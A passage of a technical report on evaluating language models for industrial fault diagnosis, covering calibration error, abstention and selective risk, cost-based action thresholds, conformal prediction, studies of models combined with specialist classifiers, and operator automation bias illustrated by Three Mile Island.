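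The 48% comes from older models answering exam questions, so it does not carry over to a plant, but the reasons for the false agreement may. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement depended on their position. An engineer who gives a model a list of candidate faults should therefore shuffle the list between runs. Agreement from a second model is weaker confirmation than it appears, because some Claude and GPT models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

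Majority voting can reduce accuracy. If a model names the right fault 40% of the time and the same wrong fault the other 60%, a vote among 21 answers is right only 17% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems it tested.

Written reasoning makes a model's errors rarer and more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten comparisons (for example, 51% instead of 38% on one set of maths problems). The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain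 vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test.

### Stated confidence and calibration error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts the diagnoses into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

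where nₖ is the number of diagnoses in group k and N is the total. If a model gives 100 diagnoses at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. If it gives another 100 at 60% confidence and 65 of those are right, the second group's gap is 0.05 and the overall ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. Small groups make the figure unreliable. Even 70 right out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy between 60% and 79%.

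A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every diagnosis is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help an operator tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Engineers can correct a model's confidence after the fact, for example by reading its "90%" as 70%. According to *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), such a correction cannot add information that the original score lacked, and better scores do not always lead to better decisions.

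Current models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. Overconfidence is worse when the right answer is missing from the options. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna legal questions, some of which had no correct option. The model chose an option anyway on 60% of those questions, with an average confidence of 91%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) over the whole trial was 0.29. The same error could occur in a maintenance system that asks a model to choose from a list of pump faults when the real fault is a drifting transmitter.

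Confidence should also fall when evidence is missing. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models so that their confidence matched how often they answered correctly from the available evidence. On clinical diagnosis and questions that require several facts, this cut the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) by up to 60%. A removal test can also check whether confidence responds to missing evidence. If the model still reports 90% confidence after the motor current is removed, its confidence doesn't depend on that evidence.

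### Coverage and selective risk

If confidence does separate good diagnoses from bad ones, a model can abstain on the doubtful cases and leave them to a person. Coverage is the share of cases in which it gives a diagnosis, and selective risk is the share of those diagnoses that are wrong. Take 100 invented cases:

| Confidence | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 2 |
| 80% | 30 | 6 |
| 60% | 20 | 8 |
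| 40% | 10 | 6 |

With no abstention, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 22%. If the model abstains when its confidence is below 60%, coverage falls to 90% and risk to 18%. Raising the threshold to 80% reduces coverage to 70% and risk to 11%, and raising it to 95% reduces coverage to 40% and risk to 5%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites a 1970 paper by Chow on this trade-off between errors and rejections.

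Suppliers should report both coverage and selective risk, because either can look good alone. A model that answers only the easiest 5% of cases can have almost no errors. Misra and colleagues want calibration, coverage and selective risk reported among the main results for any industrial adviser, since operators may act on a confident wrong answer or ignore a hesitant right one. Selective risk, like accuracy, should be reported separately for each severity level.

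When a model abstains, someone has to diagnose the case, and the plant keeps running in its present state until they do. At 70% coverage, this happens in 30% of cases.

### When a fault is probable enough to act on

The right limit depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability of the fault, N the cost of a needless action, and M the extra cost of leaving a real fault untreated. Acting costs (1 − p)N on average and waiting costs pM. Acting is therefore cheaper when

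(1 − p)N < pM, so p > N / (N + M)

Suppose that a needless pump switch and inspection costs €2,000 and a missed pump fault costs €18,000. Switching then costs less on average when the probability of a pump fault is above 2,000/(2,000 + 18,000) = 10%. At the 60% probability from the site's records, switching costs €800 on average and waiting costs €10,800, so the crew should switch pumps.

Poor calibration matters when it moves p across the threshold. Here, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 60% or 90%. But suppose the proposed action is a shutdown that costs €80,000 if needless, while a missed fault costs €20,000. The threshold is then 80%. A model that states 90% but is right only 70% of the time would trigger the shutdown, at an average cost of €24,000, compared with €14,000 for waiting.

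The rule compares only two options, which is its main weakness in the cooling-water case. If a technician can check the flow with a portable meter for €200, and the pump can safely run for another hour, checking first is cheaper than switching at once. The meter would also reveal the drift. The rule fails in other situations as well:

- The action may be dangerous in itself or may not cure the fault.
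- Several faults may be possible, each requiring a different action.
- A missed fault could injure someone, and the plant has no acceptable price to put in the formula.
- The probability may come from cases unlike the present one.

For these reasons, a protective trip should act at its fixed limit whatever probability a model assigns, and passing the case to a person should be a permitted action.

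Ordinary software should apply the confidence threshold for abstaining, because language models apply it poorly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models with increasing penalties for wrong answers. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they abstained less often than that confidence and the penalty warranted. They would have scored higher by following a simple rule based on their stated confidence.

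### Conformal prediction

Instead of abstaining, a system can return several candidate faults. Conformal prediction chooses the candidates so that the true fault is among them at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%. Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, applied it to bearing faults. The method needs a calibration set of cases with known causes that played no part in training:

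1. For each calibration case, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true fault.
2. For the new case, calculate the same score s(y) for every candidate fault y.
3. Compare each candidate with the N calibration scores: p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores larger than s(y)) / (N + 1).
4. Keep every candidate whose p(y) is greater than α, the accepted rate of missing the true fault.

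Suppose the model gives the pump 0.6, the transmitter 0.3 and the valve 0.1, so their scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Of 19 calibration scores, eight are larger than 0.4, three are larger than 0.7 and none is larger than 0.9, so the values of p(y) are 9/20, 4/20 and 1/20. With α at 10%, the set contains the pump and the transmitter. A crew that receives both names has a reason to check the transmitter before switching pumps.

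The guarantee requires the new case to resemble the calibration cases in the sense statisticians call exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the cases occurred carries no information. The true fault's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls among the worst 10% at most 10% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated.

A stricter guarantee takes more data. At 99%, ruling out any candidate requires at least 99 calibration cases. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) used a 99% level to diagnose ten types of failure in railway track circuits. It argues that a diagnosis that lists two likely failure types at that level is useful for planning maintenance.

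A large set of possible answers helps much less. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to language models on the IBM questions about failures and sensors that Damarla and Zhu later used. For 90% of the sets to contain the right answer, the models had to include about three options per set on average, and no question had more than five options.

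### How a new operating regime breaks the guarantee

If the cooling-water site installs a variable-speed drive, the flow will fall whenever the drive slows the pump. None of the calibration cases includes this behaviour, so their scores no longer indicate how wrong the model can be. The 90% guarantee then lapses, even though the software will keep printing sets that look the same as before.

In medical studies, coverage has fallen far below its target on new data. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), coverage dropped from 97% to 22%, against a target of 90%, when the researchers applied their kidney disease models to a different group of patients. Two of the models still returned a single answer for almost every patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution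 Shift* (2026) reports coverage ranging from 12% to 100% on later COVID-19 data, although it had been close to 90% in validation.

A change in the mix of faults can lower a conformal predictor's coverage, even if each fault looks the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) explains that the coverage guarantee applies to all cases together, not to each class separately. If leaks make up 1% of the calibration cases, a system could miss every leak and still reach 90% coverage, but its coverage would fall if leaks became more common.

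The remedy is to recalibrate on cases from the new regime, but the resulting prediction sets may rule out few labels. Mei and colleagues trained five neural networks on one bearing dataset and tested them on another with four possible labels, where they were right only 24–36% of the time. After calibration on the new data, coverage met its target, but at a 10% risk the sets contained between 3.0 and 3.8 of the four labels on average.

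Mei and colleagues also claim that their method limits false alarms on healthy machines to the chosen risk. Their procedure does not ensure this, because it reports a fault whenever the set contains a fault label, even if the set also contains "normal". Only one of the four labels is "normal", so any set with two or more labels raises an alarm. The limit would hold if the software raised an alarm only when the set did not contain "normal".

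### A Bayesian network combined with a language model

*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025) combines several of these ideas in one system for rotating machinery. A Bayesian network makes a first diagnosis by calculating the probability of each fault from features of the vibration data. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that also accepts images, then receives the features, diagnostic charts and the first diagnosis. The system runs the language model several times and uses the share of runs that choose a fault as its confidence in that fault.

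If the two diagnoses agree, the system accepts them when the higher confidence passes a threshold. If they disagree, it accepts the language model's diagnosis when that model's confidence passes the threshold and exceeds the network's by a set margin. Otherwise, the system abstains and requests a manual review or more data. It therefore never accepts the network's diagnosis when the two disagree. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the language model has already received the network's answer.

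Finally, temperature scaling adjusts the confidence. It divides the scores for the faults by a constant before converting them into probabilities, using the same formula as the sampling temperature. Wu chose the constant on validation data and reports these results:

| System | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network alone | 67.1% | 0.215 |
| Conventional neural network | 79.3% | 0.121 |
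| Combined system before scaling | 95.7% | 0.188 |
| Combined system after scaling | 95.7% | 0.041 |

The gains are large, but the evidence for them is weak. The "network" is a naive Bayes classifier, the simplest kind, which treats the features as independent once the fault is known. The dataset has 2,100 samples covering six faults and healthy operation, and only about 210 of them are in the test set. Wu describes the data as coming from a real industrial environment in one passage and as simulated in another, and does not say whether samples from the same machine stayed together when the data was split. Wu also does not report the abstention rate, so the 95.7% could cover all cases or only those the system answered.

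Some of the confidence figures are also inconsistent. In two case studies, the "calibrated" confidence is the same 85% given in the language model's report, although the system is supposed to calculate confidence from vote shares and then adjust it. Most of the 0.188 calibration error before scaling must also come from confidence that was too low, although Wu attributes it to overconfidence. A system that is right 95.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 4.3 points on average.

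Wu also reports an average selective risk of 0.211 across all levels of coverage before scaling. With an error rate of 4.3%, that average could not exceed about 0.18, even if every error had higher confidence than every correct answer. Abstentions may affect these figures in a way the paper does not explain. The architecture is more useful as a design than as evidence that it works, at least until someone repeats the experiment with a documented dataset.

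### A check from outside the model

Chen and colleagues check bearing diagnoses using the gap between estimated and theoretical frequency, which does not depend on the neural network's confidence. Their 2026 paper also compares how well the gap and the network's confidence identify errors. It uses the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis is rated more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

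| Signal | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| Frequency gap | 0.970 | 0.871 |

The network's confidence was the better signal on both datasets, but the frequency gap still helped to separate right from wrong diagnoses when confidence was high, which is where a confidence threshold is least useful. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap alongside confidence. The heat balance could be used the same way in the cooling-water case, since it contradicts the pump diagnosis no matter how many of the 20 answers agree on that diagnosis.

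## Checking whether the language model improves on the diagnostic tools beneath it

Many plants already run a specialist model, such as a heat balance on the cooling water or a trained classifier. It does one diagnostic task, and engineers can measure its error rate. If a plant has a language model interpret the specialist's output, operators receive the language model's answer, and the specialist's error rate does not apply to that answer. Even if the heat balance correctly points to the flow transmitter, the language model may still answer "impeller wear" after receiving this result and the trends. When the specialist is wrong, the language model may copy its answer in a case that the language model would have diagnosed correctly on its own.

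| Specialist | Model alone | Combination | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Still wrong | Missed correction |
| Wrong | Right | Now wrong | Harmful acceptance |

An ideal selector would choose the correct diagnosis whenever either the language model or the diagnostic tool is right. Nobody can build one, because choosing this way requires knowing the true fault, but engineers can calculate its score after a test. That score is the highest a plant could reach by choosing between the two diagnoses.

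### Seven models above a classifier

Kim tested language models on five public datasets in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (October 2026). Three contain bearing vibration data (Case Western Reserve, Paderborn and XJTU-SY). The other two come from the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant and the Lam 9600, a commercial machine that etches semiconductor wafers. The full panel had seven models: Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, Qwen 3.8 from Alibaba, Kimi K3 from Moonshot and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai.

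Each case took three calls to the model. It first diagnosed the case from the evidence alone, then received the identical prompt again, and then received that prompt with an added statement giving another source's diagnosis. The repeat call was needed to separate the effect of the added statement from the ordinary variation in the model's answers.

The main test used 150 Tennessee Eastman runs, 25 of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults. The specialist was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained on 300 other runs. Kim chose it using a separate development set and fixed the protocol before the evaluation. The language models received a numerical summary of 52 process variables and a definition of each fault.

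| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone (mean of seven) | 64.67% |
| Language model with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Ideal selector | 92.76% |

Giving the models the specialist classifier's diagnosis raised their accuracy by 12.8 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 15.9), but they were still 5.9 points less accurate than the classifier alone (interval 0.7 to 12.0). A plant that already had this classifier would, on average, have got more diagnoses right without the language model.

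### Where the combination went wrong

Seven models with 150 runs each give 1,050 diagnoses. Kim reports the errors in each group below. The sizes of the first and last groups follow from the accuracies.

| Which source was right | Diagnoses | Combination wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 9 |
| Only the specialist | 295 | 140 |
| Only the language model | 99 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 73 |

The models failed to correct 140 of the 295 errors that the specialist's diagnosis could have fixed (47.5%), and they abandoned 15 of the 99 correct diagnoses that only they had made (15.2%). Compared with the specialist alone, the combination lost 149 correct diagnoses (those 140, plus nine that both had got right) and gained 87 (84 that only the model had got right and three that neither had). The net loss of 62 diagnoses out of 1,050 accounts for the 5.9-point difference.

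In 94 of the 99 cases, the plant was running normally and the specialist had raised a false alarm, so the models could help mainly by rejecting false alarms. This specialist reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs, whereas the language models alone did so in 8 of 175 attempts. With the specialist's diagnosis in the prompt, they did so in 17. In 14 of the 15 harmful acceptances, the model copied one of the specialist's false alarms. Chance variation is an unlikely explanation, because the repeat calls never produced the specialist's wrong answer in these cases.

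### Models that accept almost everything or nothing

The averages combine very different behaviour. The accuracies of the models alone in this table follow from Kim's counts.

| Model | Alone | Combination | Correct specialist diagnoses accepted | Own correct diagnoses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
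| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |

Both models scored well, but neither made much use of having two diagnoses to choose from. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly every correction but also dropped most of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong, so it got only one more run right than the specialist did alone. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the 15 corrections available to it, and its accuracy did not change. Alone, it was exactly as accurate as the specialist, and each was right on 15 runs that the other got wrong. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given an accuracy of 93.3%.

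### Changing the prompt, the specialist and the reasoning effort

Kim then tried to reduce the errors. In one prompt, Kim told the models that both sources could be wrong and that they should choose the diagnosis better supported by the evidence rather than automatically defer to either source. A second prompt added the model's own earlier diagnosis to those instructions. In a third test, Kim kept the original prompt but replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

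| Condition | Specialist | Combination | Missed corrections | Harmful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Instruction to weigh both sources | 83.3% | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| Same instruction, plus the earlier answer | 83.3% | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
| Random forest | 84.0% | 78.2% | 116 of 272 | 10 of 72 |

The instruction made the models more sceptical of the specialist whether it was right or wrong. This did not help overall, because the cases where the specialist could correct a model's mistake were three times as common as those where it could mislead a model that was right. Showing a model its own earlier answer strengthened the effect. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 79.3% to 65.3% when the prompt included its own diagnosis as well as the instruction. The earlier answer always came immediately before the request to decide,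 so its position in the prompt may have contributed.

More reasoning effort raised accuracy across four models by 5.2 points without the specialist but by only 2.2 points with it, and the interval for the second gain included zero. The share of missed corrections barely changed, from 50.9% to 51.5%, while harmful acceptances rose from 6 of 57 to 11 of 58.

### Giving the model physically relevant evidence

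The most effective change was to the evidence the model received, and Kim tested it on the Case Western bearings. In one version, the model received general statistics of the vibration signal. In the other, it also received the frequency that each kind of bearing damage should produce, the measured peaks near those frequencies, and a note on which fault each frequency indicates. Kim then added to the prompt that an engineer who had inspected the machine suspected a particular fault, and deliberately named the wrong one.

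The measure was

harmful switching = P(wrong after advice | right at first) − P(wrong on the repeat | right at first)

On cases that a model had diagnosed correctly in both versions, mean harmful switching fell from 34.1% to 9.5%, and six of the seven models improved. The experiment measured only whether models resisted wrong advice, not whether they used correct advice.

Better evidence can also shift errors from one kind to another. On the XJTU-SY bearings, the physical version cut the share of faults that the models classified as normal from 48.3% to 0.6%, but raised false alarms on healthy bearings from 26.1% to 87.5%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. On Tennessee Eastman development runs, grouping the same measurements by plant subsystem did not reduce harmful switching, possibly because it gave the models no new physical information.

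### How far the result carries

The main result comes from one simulated plant and six of its operating conditions. Kim also required the specialist to make at least 15 errors on the development set, and preferred the candidate with more cases that only a language model got right. The experiment could not have measured much without such cases, but selecting for them makes the 9.4-point gap between the specialist and an ideal selector larger than should be expected at most plants.

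When a specialist is very accurate, a language model has fewer errors to correct and more correct diagnoses to overturn. On the Case Western bearings, the two specialists made only three and six errors in 72 cases. All 28 combinations of model, evidence and specialist scored below the stronger source, but the specialists' errors were too few for reliable inference. On the other two bearing datasets, 22 comparisons met the conditions Kim had set. Three combinations were worse than their stronger source, one was better, and 18 were inconclusive. The Lam 9600 data had no specialist, but deliberately wrong advice overturned six of 23 correct judgments.

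The prompt may have encouraged missed corrections. It labelled the specialist's diagnosis "not itself physical evidence" and gave no probability or record of past accuracy, so the models had little reason to prefer it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in other tasks. They put plausible errors into what tools returned to 14 models. On average, the models adopted the false content in 68.0% of cases for web searches, 40.1% for summaries by another model and 35.5% for calculations. The models adopted a false number much more often when it came from a calculation tool than when it appeared in the user's message. A plant therefore also has to test how the specialist's diagnosis is presented to the model.

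The direction of a specialist's error may matter too. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that false assurances of safety misled models auditing software more than false alarms did.

*Agentic4PDM* is the best counterexample to Kim's result. Its language model corrected a conventional classifier's error in 19.9% of all cases and introduced a new error in 10.2%, a net gain of 9.7 points averaged over a bearing and a motor dataset. Even when two classifiers agreed, the net gain was 8.0 points. Its model can order new measurements, whereas Kim's models received only a label. It must also name the unresolved property of the signal and commit to a set of measurements before it receives any result. The host program then tries each measurement tool on reference signals with known faults. A tool's result counts as checked support only if the tool classifies all of these signals correctly.

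On the bearing data, which had three possible answers, removing these two controls lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 36.3%. Both figures are low, and the researchers selected the public test cases, so the gain may not carry over to a strong classifier in a plant. The system also did best on the full set of 330 unfiltered test samples from a customer's production line.

### Liang and Sin's framework and its judge

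*A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* (Liang and Sin, 2026) gives the language model a more limited role. An operator asks about a sample of Tennessee Eastman data, and the model calls a neural network that returns a probability for each fault. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, the model reports that fault. Otherwise, it must call an ensemble of networks and report the alternatives as well. In earlier tests on difficult faults, the single network was right 68.04% of the time and the ensemble 73.67%.

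The study compared ten language models on 100 samples, half of which had high uncertainty. A fixed program checked whether each model had called the right tool. A second language model, the judge, scored the diagnosis and the quality of the report. The judge received the true fault and gave 1 point if the report named it first, 0.5 if it appeared among the alternatives and 0 otherwise.

The best accuracy score was about 0.83, even when a model followed the tool rule every time. Liang and Sin conclude that the diagnostic tools set this limit. That is plausible, but the score is hard to compare with a classifier's accuracy because a model earns half a point for listing the right fault as an alternative. A model that named the right fault first in 66% of cases and listed it as an alternative in the other 34% would also score 0.83. Liang and Sin did not score the neural networks alone on the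 same 100 samples in the same way, so the experiment cannot show whether the language model improved the diagnosis.

The judge's ratings of report quality need more caution. For sample 4201, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed fault 15 first, with about 30% confidence, and faults 21 and 9 as alternatives. The accuracy score was 0.5, so the leading diagnosis was wrong, but the report received 5 out of 5 for quality. The rating is partly fair, because the report included the true fault and made the uncertainty clear. But its advice to check for symptoms of faults 15 and 21 didn't include any of those symptoms, even though the judge was supposed to rate whether an operator could act on the report.

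Liang and Sin describe human feedback as the most reliable method and chose a model judge to save time and money, but they report no comparison of its ratings with operators' ratings. Medical research gives reasons for making that comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that such judges mistake good presentation for good content, and that a judge may miss errors that its own family of models tends to make. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians' ratings differed from those of model judges.

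Chen and colleagues had experienced machining engineers compare the language model's tool-wear report with two versions that ordinary software had filled in from templates, without knowing which was which. The engineers preferred the language model's report, but the better template closed most of the gap between the basic template and the language model. A plant that wants a language model for its clear reports should test it against a good template.

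### The comparison a plant should run

A plant should run four methods on the same cases, which should resemble its own and have confirmed causes.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Specialist alone | What accuracy does the plant already have? |
| Language model alone | Does the model get cases right that the specialist misses? |
| Combination | Does it beat the stronger of the two sources? |
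| Fixed rule for disagreements | Could ordinary software do as well? |

The stronger source is the one with the better overall score, usually the specialist. Engineers should count missed corrections and harmful acceptances separately for each fault, and repeat the unaided call to measure ordinary variation. The test need not be expensive, as Kim paid about $426 for all the model calls in the study.

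Only the cases that exactly one of two methods gets right help show which method is more accurate. Suppose that in 150 cases the combination fixes eight of the specialist's errors and adds 14 new ones. Its accuracy is then four percentage points lower, but 22 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly 29% of the time. The plant would need more cases before concluding that the language model does harm, and would have no evidence that the model helps.

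Kim did not test a fixed rule, but the published counts allow rough estimates for two. The simpler rule accepts a diagnosis when both sources agree and passes disagreements to a person. On the Tennessee Eastman runs, it would have sent 38% to 45% of diagnoses to a person, and at most 12% of the rest would have been wrong. These figures are bounds because Kim does not report how often both sources gave the same wrong answer. Whether the rule is acceptable depends on how many cases the staff can handle.

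The other rule uses the models' strength on normal runs by accepting a language model's answer of "normal" and otherwise following the specialist. This would have removed 94 false alarms, but it would also have discarded a correct specialist diagnosis every time a model called a real fault normal. Only the specialist was right in 291 diagnoses of real faults, so the rule would have been more accurate than the specialist only if the models had answered "normal" in fewer than 94 of them. Kim does not report that number. Even at equal accuracy, the rule might be worse because it replaces false alarms with missed faults. Since the idea comes from these 150 runs, a fair test would need new ones.

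*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes software for mathematical problems that tells the model to accept a calculation if a confidence score passes a threshold. The tool-wear system's software requests a review if the main classifier's confidence is below 0.85 or a second classifier disagrees. The language model reports the resulting action code but cannot change it. Chen and colleagues have not calibrated the 0.85 threshold, so another plant should choose its own using development cases.

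A plant can also avoid the conflict by having the language model prepare the specialist's input. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tested this for appendicitis in children. A small language model extracted the clinical features, and a trained classifier made the prediction. On patients from another hospital, the system missed 15 cases, compared with 57 when the same language model made the diagnosis itself. But it correctly cleared only 39.4% of the patients who did not have appendicitis. In a plant, the language model could read shift notes and pass "valve untouched since 08:00" to the heat-balance tool. The four-way comparison would then also need a version in which a person enters the same facts, because a misread note could cause a wrong diagnosis even when the specialist works correctly.

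## How operators are led to a wrong action

The comparisons so far score diagnoses, but a wrong diagnosis does harm only if someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. An operator who doubts the diagnosis can check the flow with a portable meter. Whether operators do so depends on how the diagnosis reaches them, what else is on the screen and how much time they have.

### From a sentence to the wrong pump

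Suppose that at 14:00 the cooling-water crew receives the model's original answer, in which it said the cause was probably impeller wear and recommended switching to the standby pump and inspecting. The rest of this sequence is invented.

| Step | In the cooling-water case | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads a hypothesis as a finding | The operator tells a colleague that pump A is worn | A note beside the answer: "Nobody has inspected this pump" |
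| A qualification goes missing | The handover log says "Pump A worn, switch to B", without "probably" and without mentioning the model | Separate log fields for observations and suspicions |
| Attention moves away from contrary instruments | The operator opens the pump's vibration page and never looks at the motor current or the downstream temperature | Those two trends on the same screen as the answer |
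| The crew acts on the wrong equipment | They start pump B, stop pump A and begin to dismantle it | A reading from a portable meter before the switch |
| The crew recognises the error late | The flow reading stays at 96, and they suspect a blocked valve | A rule to reopen the diagnosis if the reading does not recover |

The unchanged reading is strong evidence against a pump fault, because two pumps would have to deliver exactly the same low flow. But a crew convinced the flow is low may open the valve until the reading returns to 120. If the transmitter reads 20% low, the true flow is then 150, and the water warms by only 6.4 °C instead of 8 °C. Meanwhile, pump A is dismantled, so the exchanger will have no cooling water if pump B fails.

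Only the first two steps involve the wording of the answer. The others depend on the screens, the procedures and the crew's habits. Any misleading indication can lead to them, even one from a simple lamp.

### Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made this kind of mistake without AI in 1979. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed what they saw and did.

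Early on 28 March, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, which meant only that the valve had been commanded to close. The operators thought it meant that the valve had actually closed.

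Cooling water escaped through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace it, but a gauge showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. The operators' training had stressed the danger of overfilling that tank, so they shut down one emergency pump and throttled the other. But the system as a whole was losing water, and the core overheated and about half of it melted. The Commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in its early stages.

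There was evidence against their view. The temperature in the pipe downstream of the relief valve reached 285 °F (141 °C), and the plant's emergency procedure gave 200 °F (93 °C) as a sign of an open valve. But the operators were used to high readings there because a valve had been leaking before the accident. Some other key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. One operator testified that the crew finally closed a backup valve because a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it.

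The light worked correctly, and anyone could have learned what it meant by looking up its wiring. The source of a generated sentence is harder to trace. "The relief valve is closed" could come from a position sensor, the command signal or general knowledge of relief valves, and the operator can tell which only if the system records the source. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to install a direct indication of relief-valve position. A screen that shows a language model's output also needs to distinguish between a command, a reading and the actual state of the equipment.

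### Wrong actions, missed problems and rejected advice

A commission error is a wrong action taken because an aid recommended it, such as switching pumps when the actual fault is a drifted transmitter. An omission error is a problem missed because the aid did not report it. A language model can lead to an omission error even when its answer is partly right. If the impeller is worn and the transmitter has also drifted, an answer that names only the impeller may stop the crew from looking for the drift.

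Operators can also reject correct advice. If the model had correctly identified the transmitter as faulty, a crew that distrusted it might still have dismantled the pump. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system. A remedy that only makes operators more suspicious may therefore prevent some accidents but cause others.

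### How often people follow wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias with older automation, as in aviation, and with AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It adds that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

In Kahn and colleagues' own experiment, the rate at which people switched to follow wrong AI advice depended heavily on which trials were counted. The experiment compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier images, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which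 the advice was right. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. They analysed 1,592 trials for the public, which is about the number of easy trials with AI advice of any kind (half of 7,020, times 45%, is 1,580). The count therefore seems to include people who were right from the start and whose answer the AI confirmed. These people had no reason to switch, yet the study counted anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice. It is unclear how often participants rejected a correction they needed.

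Wrong AI advice can also mislead experts doing their own work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after two weeks, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Some of those changes could be ordinary variation, since the experts didn't make a second unaided estimate. Time pressure didn't make such changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

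The same study measured how far people move towards advice. A standard measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an operator puts the chance of a pump fault at 30%, the model's estimate is 90% and the operator settles on 60%, the operator has moved 30 of the 60 points towards the model, so the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did, and that its influence was greater under time pressure. They interpret this as anchoring, an excessive pull towards a piece of information. But equal weighting is reasonable when an adviser is independent and about as good as the person advised. It becomes a problem if operators give bad advice the same weight.

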